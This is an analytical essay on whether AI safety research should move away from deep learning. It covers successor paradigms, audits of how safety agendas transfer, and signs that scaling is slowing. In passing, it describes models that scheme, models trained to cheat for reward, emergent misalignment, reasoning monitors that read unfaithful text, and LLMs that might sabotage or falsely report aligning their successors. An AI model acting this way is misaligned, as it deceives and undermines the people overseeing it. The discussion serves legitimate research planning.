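# When to move AI safety research away from deep learning: indicators and decision rules

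## What it would mean for AI to move beyond deep learning

Deep learning is a way of building AI systems by training many-layered neural networks on data. Since the early 2010s, developers have used it to build most leading AI systems, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Technical AI safety research tries to keep increasingly capable AI systems reliable and under human control, and most of its researchers study deep learning systems, especially LLMs. If engineers began building the most capable AI another way, part of that research would lose its value, and the people who fund or direct it would have to decide when to shift to the new approach.

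Forecasters disagree about whether today's methods can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this arguably the central dispute in the field. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because people use the word "paradigm" for things of very different scope. A paradigm is the set of methods behind the most capable AI systems at a given time. Today's methods range from barely two years old to seventy, so a claim that the paradigm is about to end means little unless it specifies which methods will be replaced.

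### From the perceptron to the LLM

A neural network is a large formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights determine what the network does, and nobody writes them by hand. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. By 1971, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* in the AI publication Transformer, the approach had lost out to symbolic AI, in which programmers write human knowledge as explicit rules. One project of the 1970s turned doctors' accounts of how they recognise bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words.

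Deep learning revived neural networks by stacking many layers and training them together, using a procedure called gradient descent. Engineers give the network an example, measure the error L in its output, calculate how L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the error. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, showed how well this could work with enough data and computing power.

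The transformer, which dates from 2017, is one deep network architecture. Its main component, attention, allows the network to process each word in a passage using the other words relevant to it. An LLM is usually a transformer first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The error here is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Developers then tune the model with human feedback and, increasingly, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward. They have also added long reasoning before an answer, document retrieval, tool use, and software that lets the model act as an agent.

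Scaling means improving a system by adding computation, data or parameters (the weights) while leaving the method largely unchanged. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, gave the usual defence of scaling in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson". He argued that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten systems into which people built their own understanding of a problem.

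### Four levels at which a successor could appear

The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) treats this history as an evolutionary tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. A current Claude model shares a recent ancestor with every other chatbot, but only a very distant one with everything else descended from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm therefore also needs to say what the last common ancestor of AGI and LLMs will be.

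It is better to separate the transformer from the LLM when making decisions about research, although Alexander puts them at a single branching point. The dates below are his.

| Level | Origin | What a successor would give up | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 2017 | Prediction of text as the main source of ability | Transformers, gradient descent |
| Transformer | 2017 | Attention as the main wiring | Text prediction, gradient descent |
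| Deep learning | 2010 | Many-layered networks trained by gradient descent | Networks that learn by another rule, such as evolutionary search |
| Neural networks | 1950s | Weighted connections as the store of what the system has learned | Data, search, large computers |

Neither of the top two rows is a subset of the other, since engineers can train a transformer on video or build an LLM with a different architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, one of 17 safety experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that powerful models would probably need a deeper recurrent architecture that stores and manipulates abstract states instead of reasoning only in words. Such a change could replace the transformer in its present form, but the new models would still use deep learning.

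On how far down the tree the break will come, Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, because it is a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. The argument from the brain is weaker than it looks, because artificial networks take only a name and a rough idea from biology. The brain shows at most that something network-like can be enough for general intelligence, and engineers might get there first by another route. Deep learning's track record is better evidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso pointed out in the same interviews that deep learning had delivered all the breakthroughs since 2010, and he saw no reason for that to change before human-level AI.

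### Where the main alternatives sit

The best-known rival to the LLM comes from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who has since launched a start-up, AMI Labs, to pursue it. An LLM predicts the data itself, word by word. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) first compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, discards irrelevant detail, and makes its predictions about that description. The goal is a world model, a learned model of how an environment changes, including in response to actions, which an agent can use to try out a move before making it. The approach has worked on a small scale. According to the publication Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. Neural networks trained by gradient descent do both the compressing and the predicting, so JEPA is an alternative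 to the LLM but still a form of deep learning.

Another group would train systems without human text. In pure RL, a system starts without curated examples and learns from the consequences of its actions. One classic algorithm, temporal difference learning, compares successive predictions. If the system's prospects look better after a move than before, it raises its estimate of the earlier position. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go, used networks to suggest moves and judge positions, ran a search that improved on the suggestions, and trained the networks on the improved choices. RL specifies where the learning signal comes from but not what kind of model learns from it, though in practice the model is nearly always a deep network. LLM developers rely on RL too, so the disagreement is over whether a system should begin with human writing.

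Hybrid systems, which the literature calls neurosymbolic, combine neural networks with explicit symbolic parts such as logic, search or code. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives several examples. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry trains a network on mathematics problems generated with a symbolic language. AlphaGo used networks to pick out promising branches of a game tree with around 10^170 positions, far too many to search in full. Program-Aided Language models have an LLM translate a question into Python and then run the code to compute the answer. One argument for hybrids is that they can need little data. The roboticist Jiayuan Mao says a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy at answering questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another. With a symbolic reasoning step, she needs only 10 percent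 of the 700,000, and 1 percent still gives 92 percent accuracy. This is a narrow task, though, and nobody yet knows how to combine neural and symbolic parts in a general-purpose system.

It is also unclear which systems count as hybrids. By the definition above, an LLM that writes and runs Python to check its arithmetic is already one. But a system would matter for the paradigm only if its symbolic part did most of the problem-solving, or if it learned mostly by something other than gradient descent.

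Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a given specification. Its output is readable code, but the successful recent systems still use deep learning to find it. In DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which Genewein and colleagues credit with new mathematical constructions and algorithms, an LLM guides the search for better programs. Program synthesis would move beyond deep learning only if the search worked without a neural network to guide it.

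The "brain-like AGI" that the researcher Steven Byrnes expects is the hardest case to classify. Byrnes thinks LLMs get their abilities from a kind of imitation that people do not use, because an LLM trained on a certain output in a certain context will start to produce it, whereas a person who hears a friend say something odd may just wonder what the friend means. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple and powerful learning algorithm that researchers have yet to find, and that its discovery could lead to superintelligence with little warning. A system built on that algorithm would certainly replace the LLM, and it would be a neural network in the loose sense that the brain is one. But until someone finds the algorithm, it is unclear whether the system would use gradient descent on many-layered networks.

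Most of the proposed successors keep deep learning, and the rest mostly keep it as a component. If a JEPA-style world model overtook the best LLMs next year, it would matter a lot for research that depends on models reasoning in English, but it would be almost no evidence that gradient descent or neural networks were being replaced. Even careful authors conflate these levels of change. Genewein and colleagues list "Neural Paradigm is insufficient" as one possible bottleneck and define it as the failure of either large pre-trained networks or stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of the training procedure, although the failure of pre-training would be a much smaller change.

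### How the question reached AI safety

The worry that safety research might be tied to a passing technology predates ChatGPT. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for concentrating on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that people build by applying known kinds of learning algorithm with far more computing power, without discovering any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that this had a reasonable chance of happening, more than 10 percent. But researchers could start working on aligning it at once, and he thought that whatever AGI people built would probably share many of its techniques. He also guessed that alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within fifteen years, which is when the prosaic route is most likely.

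Christiano also answered the objection that nobody knows the details of future systems. Suppose the right approach to safety depends entirely on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers who assume that possibility are working on the right problem with probability p, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most 1/p times as productive. That limit is a factor of two if p is one half, but it could be a factor of twenty if p is one in twenty, so the argument only works if there are few candidates. Christiano thought the details most likely to be critical were large-scale choices of architecture, where there are fairly few candidates.

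He expected a prosaic AGI to come from RL. The field turned to text prediction instead, but LLMs still easily fit his definition, which suggests that "prosaic" is at about the same level as deep learning in Alexander's tree.

Jon Gauthier, a researcher in language and machine learning, made the opposing case in 2018 after a workshop run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Some people justify work on present-day systems by its value for much more powerful ones later, but Gauthier argued that a "paradigmatic gap" may separate the two. In his example, New York in the 1890s had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their manure and carcasses threatened public health. People swept paths across the streets, processed the carcasses in factories, and carted the manure to designated blocks. The automobile then eliminated the problem and brought new ones, exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, that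 planners in the horse era could not have prepared for.

On this account, a change of paradigm can waste research in two ways. The problem may disappear, as horse manure did when cars replaced horses. Or the problem may remain but need a different solution. Cars run people over, as horses did, but airbags and stop lights did not come from methods for handling a runaway horse. Gauthier listed the assumptions he thought vulnerable, including gradient-based learning, reinforcement learning and training a system first and deploying it afterwards. He proposed a test for anyone who doubts such an assumption: the safety question should matter, and the solution should work, whether or not the assumption holds.

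Several people who read Gauthier's draft replied that safety research might well transfer from one paradigm to the next. He accepted this for the most philosophical work but remained unconvinced about the rest, which he called an open question.

An analogy with horses cannot show how long gradient descent will last, and Gauthier admitted that his belief in coming change was an intuition. Eight years later, the three assumptions just named still describe the leading systems fairly well, but this does not refute him, because he had spoken of decades. Meanwhile, the typical object of study has changed from game-playing agents to LLMs without any departure from deep learning. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Daniel Filan noted that not long ago many people expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because it was the exciting breakthrough of the day, and that the present faith in language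 models may be the same mistake.

### Who expects what

Before leaving Meta, LeCun said that human-level AI would not come "just by scaling LLMs", though Alexander reports that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well be deep learning systems. LeCun has also called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way neural networks learn. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time advocate of such hybrids, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on AlexNet, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has now given way to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He doesn't specify the level at which the new ideas will arrive. Byrnes expects AI to move beyond LLMs at least. Alexander doubts there is much comfort in this, whoever is right, because he gives even a successor as important as deep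 learning a one-in-four chance of appearing within about five years.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation are among the doubters. Their report, as summarised in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), recommends supplementing LLMs with a portfolio of other technologies, including physics-infused neural networks, which are still a type of neural network.

People who hold these positions disagree about whether more computation will keep making models more capable and, separately, about whether those capabilities will ever amount to general intelligence. On the second question, the sceptics' best argument concerns learning from recorded data. A model that learns to act by studying other people's decisions cannot see everything those people knew, and may draw the wrong lesson about why they acted. Genewein and colleagues list this among several faults, including hallucination,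 that might force developers to stop training on large pre-collected datasets. They also agree with the sceptics that enlarging a pre-trained transformer will not by itself produce AGI. But developers stopped relying on that alone some time ago, and Genewein and colleagues think it possible that today's methods will grow into AGI through added components, without being replaced. If that happens, people may never agree on whether the paradigm changed.

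The timing also depends on whether LLMs can help to find their own successor. Some sceptics in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* think current architectures may be unable to invent the ones that would reach AGI. If they are wrong, the limits of LLMs are a poor reason to expect a long delay before AGI.

The most quoted survey on this question suggests that most of its respondents think AGI will require new ideas, but it does not show how far those ideas would depart from current methods. A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, of whom two thirds worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers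 are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the figure correctly, but its headline mentions only language models, while the panel's wording covers every current method. Scientific American describes the question as being about whether neural networks alone will be enough, which the wording does not support either. LeCun and Marcus could both answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who expects a transformer with two clever additions to be enough.

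Another question in the AAAI survey bears more directly on deep learning. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8 percent put it at half or more. The sample includes only the roughly 260 people who chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and it is unclear what half of a system's techniques would mean in practice. Taken at face value, the result points to hybrid systems that combine symbolic techniques with deep learning. The panel published the survey in March 2025, which is old for this field, and some respondents might answer differently today given AI's more recent work in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

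*Big Picture AI Safety* has a much smaller sample of 17 interviewees, but it separates the levels. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an LLM with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Of the four who discussed whether it would at least be a neural network, three said it most likely would. The fourth, David Krueger, gave a 60 to 80 percent chance that people will build it primarily from deep learning. All 17 already considered AI an existential risk to some degree, and none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have historically been among the least attached to current methods. Confidence in deep learning may therefore be lower in the wider safety field than among these interviewees.

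Two of the seven who expected an LLM added that safety researchers should focus on the current paradigm however likely it is to last, because they can experiment on LLMs today but not on a system nobody has built.

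## Finding out how much safety research depends on deep learning

Whether safety researchers are right to concentrate on deep learning depends on transfer, the share of a research result's value that remains when developers build AI differently. Gauthier and the readers of his draft argued about transfer in general, but it varies so much between lines of research that a general answer is of little use to a funder. It makes sense to audit each line in the portfolio before moving any money. This means listing the technical conditions the line relies on, checking which of them a given successor to deep learning would remove, and estimating how much of the work would still be useful.

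### What each line of research relies on

Researchers rarely spell out these conditions. The most convenient source is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to November 2025 and briefly explains how most research agendas are supposed to reduce risk. The largest agenda is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by further training. The reviewers think it depends on many assumptions, including that LLMs might scale to AGI and that a model learns broadly human concepts. They inferred these assumptions themselves. Gavin, a co-author of the 2023 edition, said then that he hadn't seen any of the companies doing this work state the reasoning he attributed to them.

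Six conditions matter most when the question is whether the work would outlast its paradigm.

| Condition | Work that relies on it | Successors that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the system by gradient descent | Fine-tuning; tracing behaviour back to training data | Networks that learn by another rule; programs found by search |
| Training ends before release | Pre-release tests; one-off corrections | Any system that keeps learning in use, including an LLM with a growing memory |
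| The system reasons in readable text | Monitoring of written reasoning | World models that plan in abstract states; recurrent models that reason internally |
| Researchers can read and change activations, the numbers passed between units | Interpretability; steering | Hybrids whose symbolic part does most of the work; unusual hardware |
| The system learned human concepts from human data | Written rules of conduct; character training | RL that starts without human text |
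| Training needs large, visible computing facilities | Compute-based governance | A much more efficient learning algorithm of any kind |

The level of a change on the evolutionary tree doesn't determine which of these conditions fail. An LLM that gained most of its new abilities by updating a memory bank would still be an LLM, but the second condition would no longer hold. A transformer could stop reasoning in words. A JEPA-style world model would remove the third condition and perhaps weaken the fifth, but it would still use gradient descent, activations and large data centres. A hybrid could make some safety work easier, because a person can read a program more easily than a matrix of weights. The auditor therefore has to check each research line against specific successors.

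### Turning the list into an estimate

A research line usually produces several things of value, such as findings, tools and trained people, and some last longer than others. If product k accounts for a share wₖ of the line's value, and a fraction sₖ of that product would survive, then transfer is T = Σ wₖsₖ.

Suppose a team trains LLMs to misbehave in order to study them, and world models then replace LLMs. Findings about LLMs make up 40 percent of the value of the team's work, and 25 percent of that value survives the change. Experimental designs make up another 40 percent, of which 90 percent survives, and staff skills make up the last 20 percent, of which 80 percent survives. Then T = 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.62. These inputs are guesses, but they let two people who disagree about T find out whether they disagree about how much of the findings' value would survive or about how much the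 findings were worth.

Safety research can also lose value without a change of paradigm. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field, a period in which deep learning became more dominant. More recently, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, and made the tool a lower priority, though the team was still studying the same kind of AI. A fair estimate of the loss from a change of paradigm therefore compares the value that survives the change with the value that would remain after the same number of years without one.

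### Applying the audit

**Black-box evaluations** test what a system does without looking inside it. Researchers use them to look for dangerous capabilities, or for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply. These evaluations don't need gradients or activations, so automated auditing tools such as Petri, which use one AI to probe another, could run on a non-LLM system that accepts the same inputs. A system that controls a robot arm would need new tasks. Interpretations of the results are less likely to carry over. A personality test that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about a system that applies what it learned in training to new situations differently. And if the system keeps learning after release, earlier scores may no longer describe it.

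AI control also depends little on deep learning, for similar reasons. It is the design of procedures for getting useful work out of an AI while assuming that the AI is trying to subvert them. Most of these procedures depend on what the AI can do and who checks its output.

**Interpretability** is the study of what a network is computing. Much of it uses sparse decomposition, which breaks a model's activity into components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then interpret each component by what activates it. There is a decent argument that this would work on other kinds of AI. A general system needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so its activity should be sparse whatever its architecture, and a few active components are easier to follow than thousands. Different systems trained on the same world may also learn similar representations, in which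 case researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's internals into concepts they have already found in LLMs. There is no comparable argument from first principles that steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, would work on other kinds of AI.

The sparsity argument still requires activations that researchers can read. Arb Research describes a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces, whose proponents argue that interpretability assumes AI runs as linear algebra on graphics processors. They expect that probes and steering will not transfer if later systems run on something else, such as brain-like hardware. This is a forecast rather than a result, but it identifies a dependence on hardware that the sparsity argument leaves out.

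**Monitoring of written reasoning** has the worst prospects outside deep learning. The monitor, a person or another AI, reads the text a model produces while working on a problem and looks for signs of deception. The method can't be used on a system that produces no such text. Even for LLMs, it works only while the text accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and Arb Research lists several papers that found it sometimes doesn't. Some general techniques might have counterparts in other kinds of AI, such as rerunning a model from an intermediate step to see which steps mattered.

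**Training-based alignment** would transfer to any successor that developers can train to do specific things. Preference data and written specifications would still describe the behaviour people want, and methods that reward a model for confessing to misconduct might also work on the successor. Detailed knowledge of how gradient descent responds to particular data would no longer apply. The whole approach would be less reliable if the successor kept learning during use, since a correction made before release might not last.

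**Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. In one design, a red team gives a model a hidden objective and blue teams try to discover it. In another, researchers train a model in environments where cheating earns a reward, then check whether it begins to misbehave elsewhere. Both designs would work on any trainable system, and the second might be able to reuse the same environments. The findings might not carry over to other systems, however. One finding is that fine-tuning an LLM on a narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive and harmful much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the LLM has learned from human writing which bad traits go together. If so, a system that was never trained on human writing might not show the effect.

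**Agent foundations** is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are. Its researchers explicitly aim for results that hold whatever an agent is made of, so transfer should be close to complete. But transfer measures only the share of value that survives a change of paradigm, so a theorem can transfer completely and still be useless if nobody can apply it to any AI. Some theoretical work also depends on deep learning. The heuristic explanations agenda, for example, tries to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave.

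**Compute-based governance** regulates AI according to the scale of training, for instance by tracking advanced chips or applying rules above a set amount of computation. It would still work after neural networks were replaced if their successor also needed enormous data centres. It could fail much sooner if someone found an algorithm that could train frontier systems on modest hardware, even if those systems were still ordinary neural networks.

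### Help from aligned LLMs

LLM safety research could also be useful indirectly, because LLMs are likely to help build whatever replaces them. Misaligned LLMs might sabotage attempts to align the successor or steer it towards their own goals. If the LLMs were trustworthy, developers could use them to monitor the successor, including in control procedures. Even research that doesn't apply directly to the successor, such as monitoring LLMs' written reasoning, could therefore matter a great deal while LLMs are designing it.

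This argument requires LLMs that don't scheme, that try hard at research whose results are difficult to check, and that don't claim to have aligned a successor when they haven't. Better-behaved LLMs may also speed up work on the successor's capabilities as well as on its safety. A funder can reasonably give a line of research credit for indirect transfer only if there will be a period when LLMs do much of the research. If a small group of people discovered a brain-like learning algorithm on their own, as Byrnes thinks possible, most of the indirect value would be lost.

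### What has happened when researchers changed architecture

In the best-known natural experiment, Chris Olah's interpretability team studied image networks for years, then switched to transformers when language models took over. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of abstraction, thought the team had restarted from roughly nothing, apart from some skills that are hard to describe. One of his readers objected that the team had made fast progress on transformers because its main ideas carried over. These included circuits, which are groups of units that together carry out a recognisable step of computation, and universality, the claim that similar circuits turn up in different networks.

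They may both be right, since the particular circuits the team found in image networks helped little with language, while the habit of looking for circuits helped a lot. In the formula above, s was low for findings and high for methods. But this evidence comes from one talented team with no comparison group, so nobody knows how quickly newcomers would have made the same progress.

Other researchers have applied interpretability methods to models other than transformer LLMs. In a paper that Arb Research lists, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and identified one part that predicts the result of a move and another that estimates how good a position is. Other papers on the list extract concepts from AlphaZero and apply sparse decomposition to image generators. Oozeer and colleagues report transferring interventions on activations from one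 LLM to another, and other researchers have translated between the internal representations of different text models without paired examples.

Successes like these show that the methods can be made to work on other networks, but two other results on the same list suggest that this is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so a mismatch between the features of two architectures may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. Sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable-looking features from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, so the method could appear to transfer to almost any network.

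A convincing test would settle the method on a transformer before applying it to another architecture of similar ability, then check whether it predicts or changes behaviour as well as before. It would include an untrained network as a control. Success on a recurrent or state-space model (an alternative to the transformer that carries a running summary of what it has read) would be evidence only that the method survives a change of architecture. All the networks in these studies learn by gradient descent, so the studies provide no direct evidence about systems that learn another way.

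### Wentworth and Greenblatt on what survives

Wentworth's answer to the problem is to look for principles that are simple and general enough to outlast the framework in which they were first proved. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for example, energy is conserved. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also holds in quantum mechanics and helped physicists work out what that theory had to look like.

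In his own field, Wentworth has proved that when information travels far enough, it is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of this result to survive even if future researchers define "information" and "distance" differently. He doesn't recommend skipping straight to the next paradigm, because without such principles there are too many possibilities to search. He suggests that empirical researchers at least look for tools that work on both image and text models, and on both transformers and the convolutional networks that came before them in image recognition.

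This test takes little effort, and any team could apply it now, but it covers only changes within deep learning. Wentworth expected the next paradigm in AI research in less than five years, but the earlier shifts he pointed to, from image classifiers to image generators to language models, all kept gradient descent. His forecast supports expecting frequent changes in the kinds of models built with deep learning, but it is little evidence about whether deep learning itself will be replaced.

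Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, thinks Wentworth overstates how much earlier work a new paradigm would invalidate. He argues that in many fields most progress consists of small improvements that combine easily. Better training data helps whatever the architecture, and a new architecture such as the state-space model Mamba can reuse many components of older ones. He also cites medicine and computer chess. Paradigm shifts have invalidated earlier work in all these fields, but not often, and he sees no obvious reason to expect one in AI safety before AI systems can replace human researchers.

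Wentworth replies that small improvements add up only after somebody has solved the field's central problem. He thinks deep learning has reached that point and alignment has not, so progress on side questions within the present approach is unlikely to carry over to whichever approach eventually works. A mechanical engineer who joined the exchange gave an example that fits both views. Robotics tends to have one or two large bottlenecks at a time, which used to be things like gearboxes and are now machine vision and batteries. But once gearboxes were good enough, later robots kept using them.

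Much of the disagreement is about when people can hand safety research over to AI. Greenblatt thinks they could do so without first solving the alignment of superintelligence, by examining whether an AI's judgement is good in general. He guesses that careful use of present methods could bring the risk of handing over to a superintelligence down to perhaps 25 percent. Wentworth thinks a safe handover requires solving the hard part of alignment first, because people would have to recognise research that looks fine but isn't, and make sure that each AI's more powerful descendants stay aligned.

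Which paradigm changes matter to a funder depends on whether Greenblatt or Wentworth is right. On Greenblatt's view, only changes that arrive before the handover count against today's research, while on Wentworth's, later ones count too, because people must be able to tell whether the AI's research would survive them. Greenblatt also points out that developers could stay with deep learning so that existing safety tools still apply, even if another method were more competitive. More safety research would then transfer, although competition would make it hard for developers to stick to that decision.

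### How much of a portfolio is exposed

We know only in broad outline how safety researchers are divided among agendas. Arb Research estimates full-time staff for most agendas, usually as a wide range, after about two hours' work on each entry. Some people appear under several agendas, and its review leaves out policy. By these estimates, iterative alignment has more than 500 people, mostly in company teams that tune models after pre-training. Reverse engineering of networks has 100 to 200, and sparse coding, which includes the work on sparse autoencoders, has 50 to 100. Most theoretical agendas have at most ten. In 2023 Gavin guessed about 1,000 people for the counterpart of iterative alignment and 80 for ambitious interpretability, but the categories have changed too much to treat the difference as a trend.

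As an example, take a portfolio with the same proportions as part of the field, using the midpoint of each range:

- 225 people on interpretability (reverse engineering and sparse coding)
- 100 on synthetic data for alignment, standing in for training-based work
- 55 on monitoring written reasoning
- 30 on emergent misalignment, standing in for model organisms
- 27.5 on control
- 25 on five theoretical agendas that don't depend on neural networks

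That makes 462.5 people. A line of research loses most of its value if its direct transfer falls below one half. Which lines fall below that threshold is a judgement based on the audit above. The last column adds 500 people who work on iterative alignment, on the assumption that their work fares like the rest of training-based work.

| What is replaced | Assumed successor | Lines that lose most of their value | Share of portfolio | Share with iterative alignment added |
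|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Recurrent LLM that still reasons in text | None | 0% | 0% |
| LLM | World model trained by gradient descent | Written reasoning | 12% | 6% |
| Deep learning | Network that keeps learning in use by another rule | The above, training-based work, model organisms | 40% | 71% |
| Neural networks | Programs found by search without a network | The above, interpretability | 89% | 95% |

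The figures are much less precise than they look. Arb's range for monitoring of written reasoning is 10 to 100 people, so the 12 percent could be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent on that basis alone. The first row would also show 12 percent if its recurrent LLM reasoned in hidden states. The example also omits black-box evaluations, and including them would lower every nonzero figure.

The most important judgement, in the third row, is that interpretability keeps at least half its value on a network that does not learn by gradient descent. Interpretability makes up nearly half of the portfolio, so if that judgement is wrong, the share exposed to the end of deep learning rises from 40 to 89 percent. The experiments so far cannot settle it, because they all used networks trained by gradient descent. Researchers could begin to test it by running standard interpretability methods on small networks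 trained by evolutionary search or other gradient-free rules, which would cost far less than moving half a portfolio without that evidence.

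## Telling whether scaling has slowed

A portfolio's exposure matters only if something is likely to replace deep learning, and the sign people mention most often is that scaling has slowed. This is worth watching because developers have little reason to abandon a method that keeps improving. But "slowing" can mean three things: training loss (the prediction error that gradient descent reduces) falls by less for each unit of added computation, capabilities rise by less each year, or developers add computation more slowly than before.

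Models can improve more slowly without scaling becoming less effective. A developer that can't get enough chips, for example, will see slower improvement even if scaling works as well as ever. Something like the opposite happened in 2025, when capabilities rose quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that these gains came largely without larger training runs.

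The return on computation matters most for a decision about paradigms. A lower return would be a limit of the method, whereas a chip shortage would also slow any rival method that needs the same chips. The return is also the hardest of the three to observe from outside.

### Why equal gains need multiplying computation

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In its simplest form it is

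L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss on text the model has not seen, C is the computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Fuller versions replace C with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

The part of the loss that computation can remove is R = A·C^(−α). To shrink R to a fraction f of its present value, a developer must multiply computation by f^(−1/α). If α is 0.05, close to the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, then 1/α is 20, and cutting R by a tenth takes (1/0.9)^20, or about eight times as much computation. The next cut of the same size takes even more computation.

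| Fall in reducible loss | Computation multiplies by | Years if computation grows fourfold a year | Years if it grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Even if compute grows at a steady fourfold a year, roughly the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, each equal reduction in loss takes longer than the one before. The scaling law predicts this, so shrinking improvements in loss are not evidence that scaling has stopped working. A large run would be evidence if its loss were above the curve fitted to smaller runs by more than those runs' scatter around the curve.

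Developers can make that comparison, but outsiders mostly can't. According to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter on AI, OpenAI showed in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the measure as a way to pace AI development. Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next fragment of text. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. A series by date shows how fast loss falls per year, but finding the return on computation also requires knowing how much computation went into each model. The developer would also have to score every model on the same text and correct for any change in how the models divide text into fragments.

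### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Pre-training loss also measures progress less completely than it used to. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, developers have put more computation into RL after pre-training and into letting models reason longer before they answer. Neither necessarily lowers pre-training loss. Bengio and colleagues report that over roughly the first nine months of 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent, and the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. They add that progress was most striking on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, which is also where RL is easiest to apply.

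The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these returns are poorer than they look. He compared the charts OpenAI published for o1 and found that RL needed about twice as many tenfold increases in computation as longer thinking did for the same improvement, so where thinking would need 100 times as much, RL would need 10,000 times as much. RL could still improve models quickly at first because developers had spent so little on it that a tenfold increase was cheap. Once RL costs about as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total cost of training several times higher. Longer thinking, by contrast, adds to the cost every time the model runs.

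Longer thinking can also stop improving results. The testing company Vals.ai ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five levels of effort, and it scored 76.7, 82, 89.8, 88.3 and 88.4 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). The model did slightly worse at the two highest settings than at the middle one, apparently because it wrote more complicated programs with more mistakes. This is only one model on one benchmark, and the extra effort might help on harder problems.

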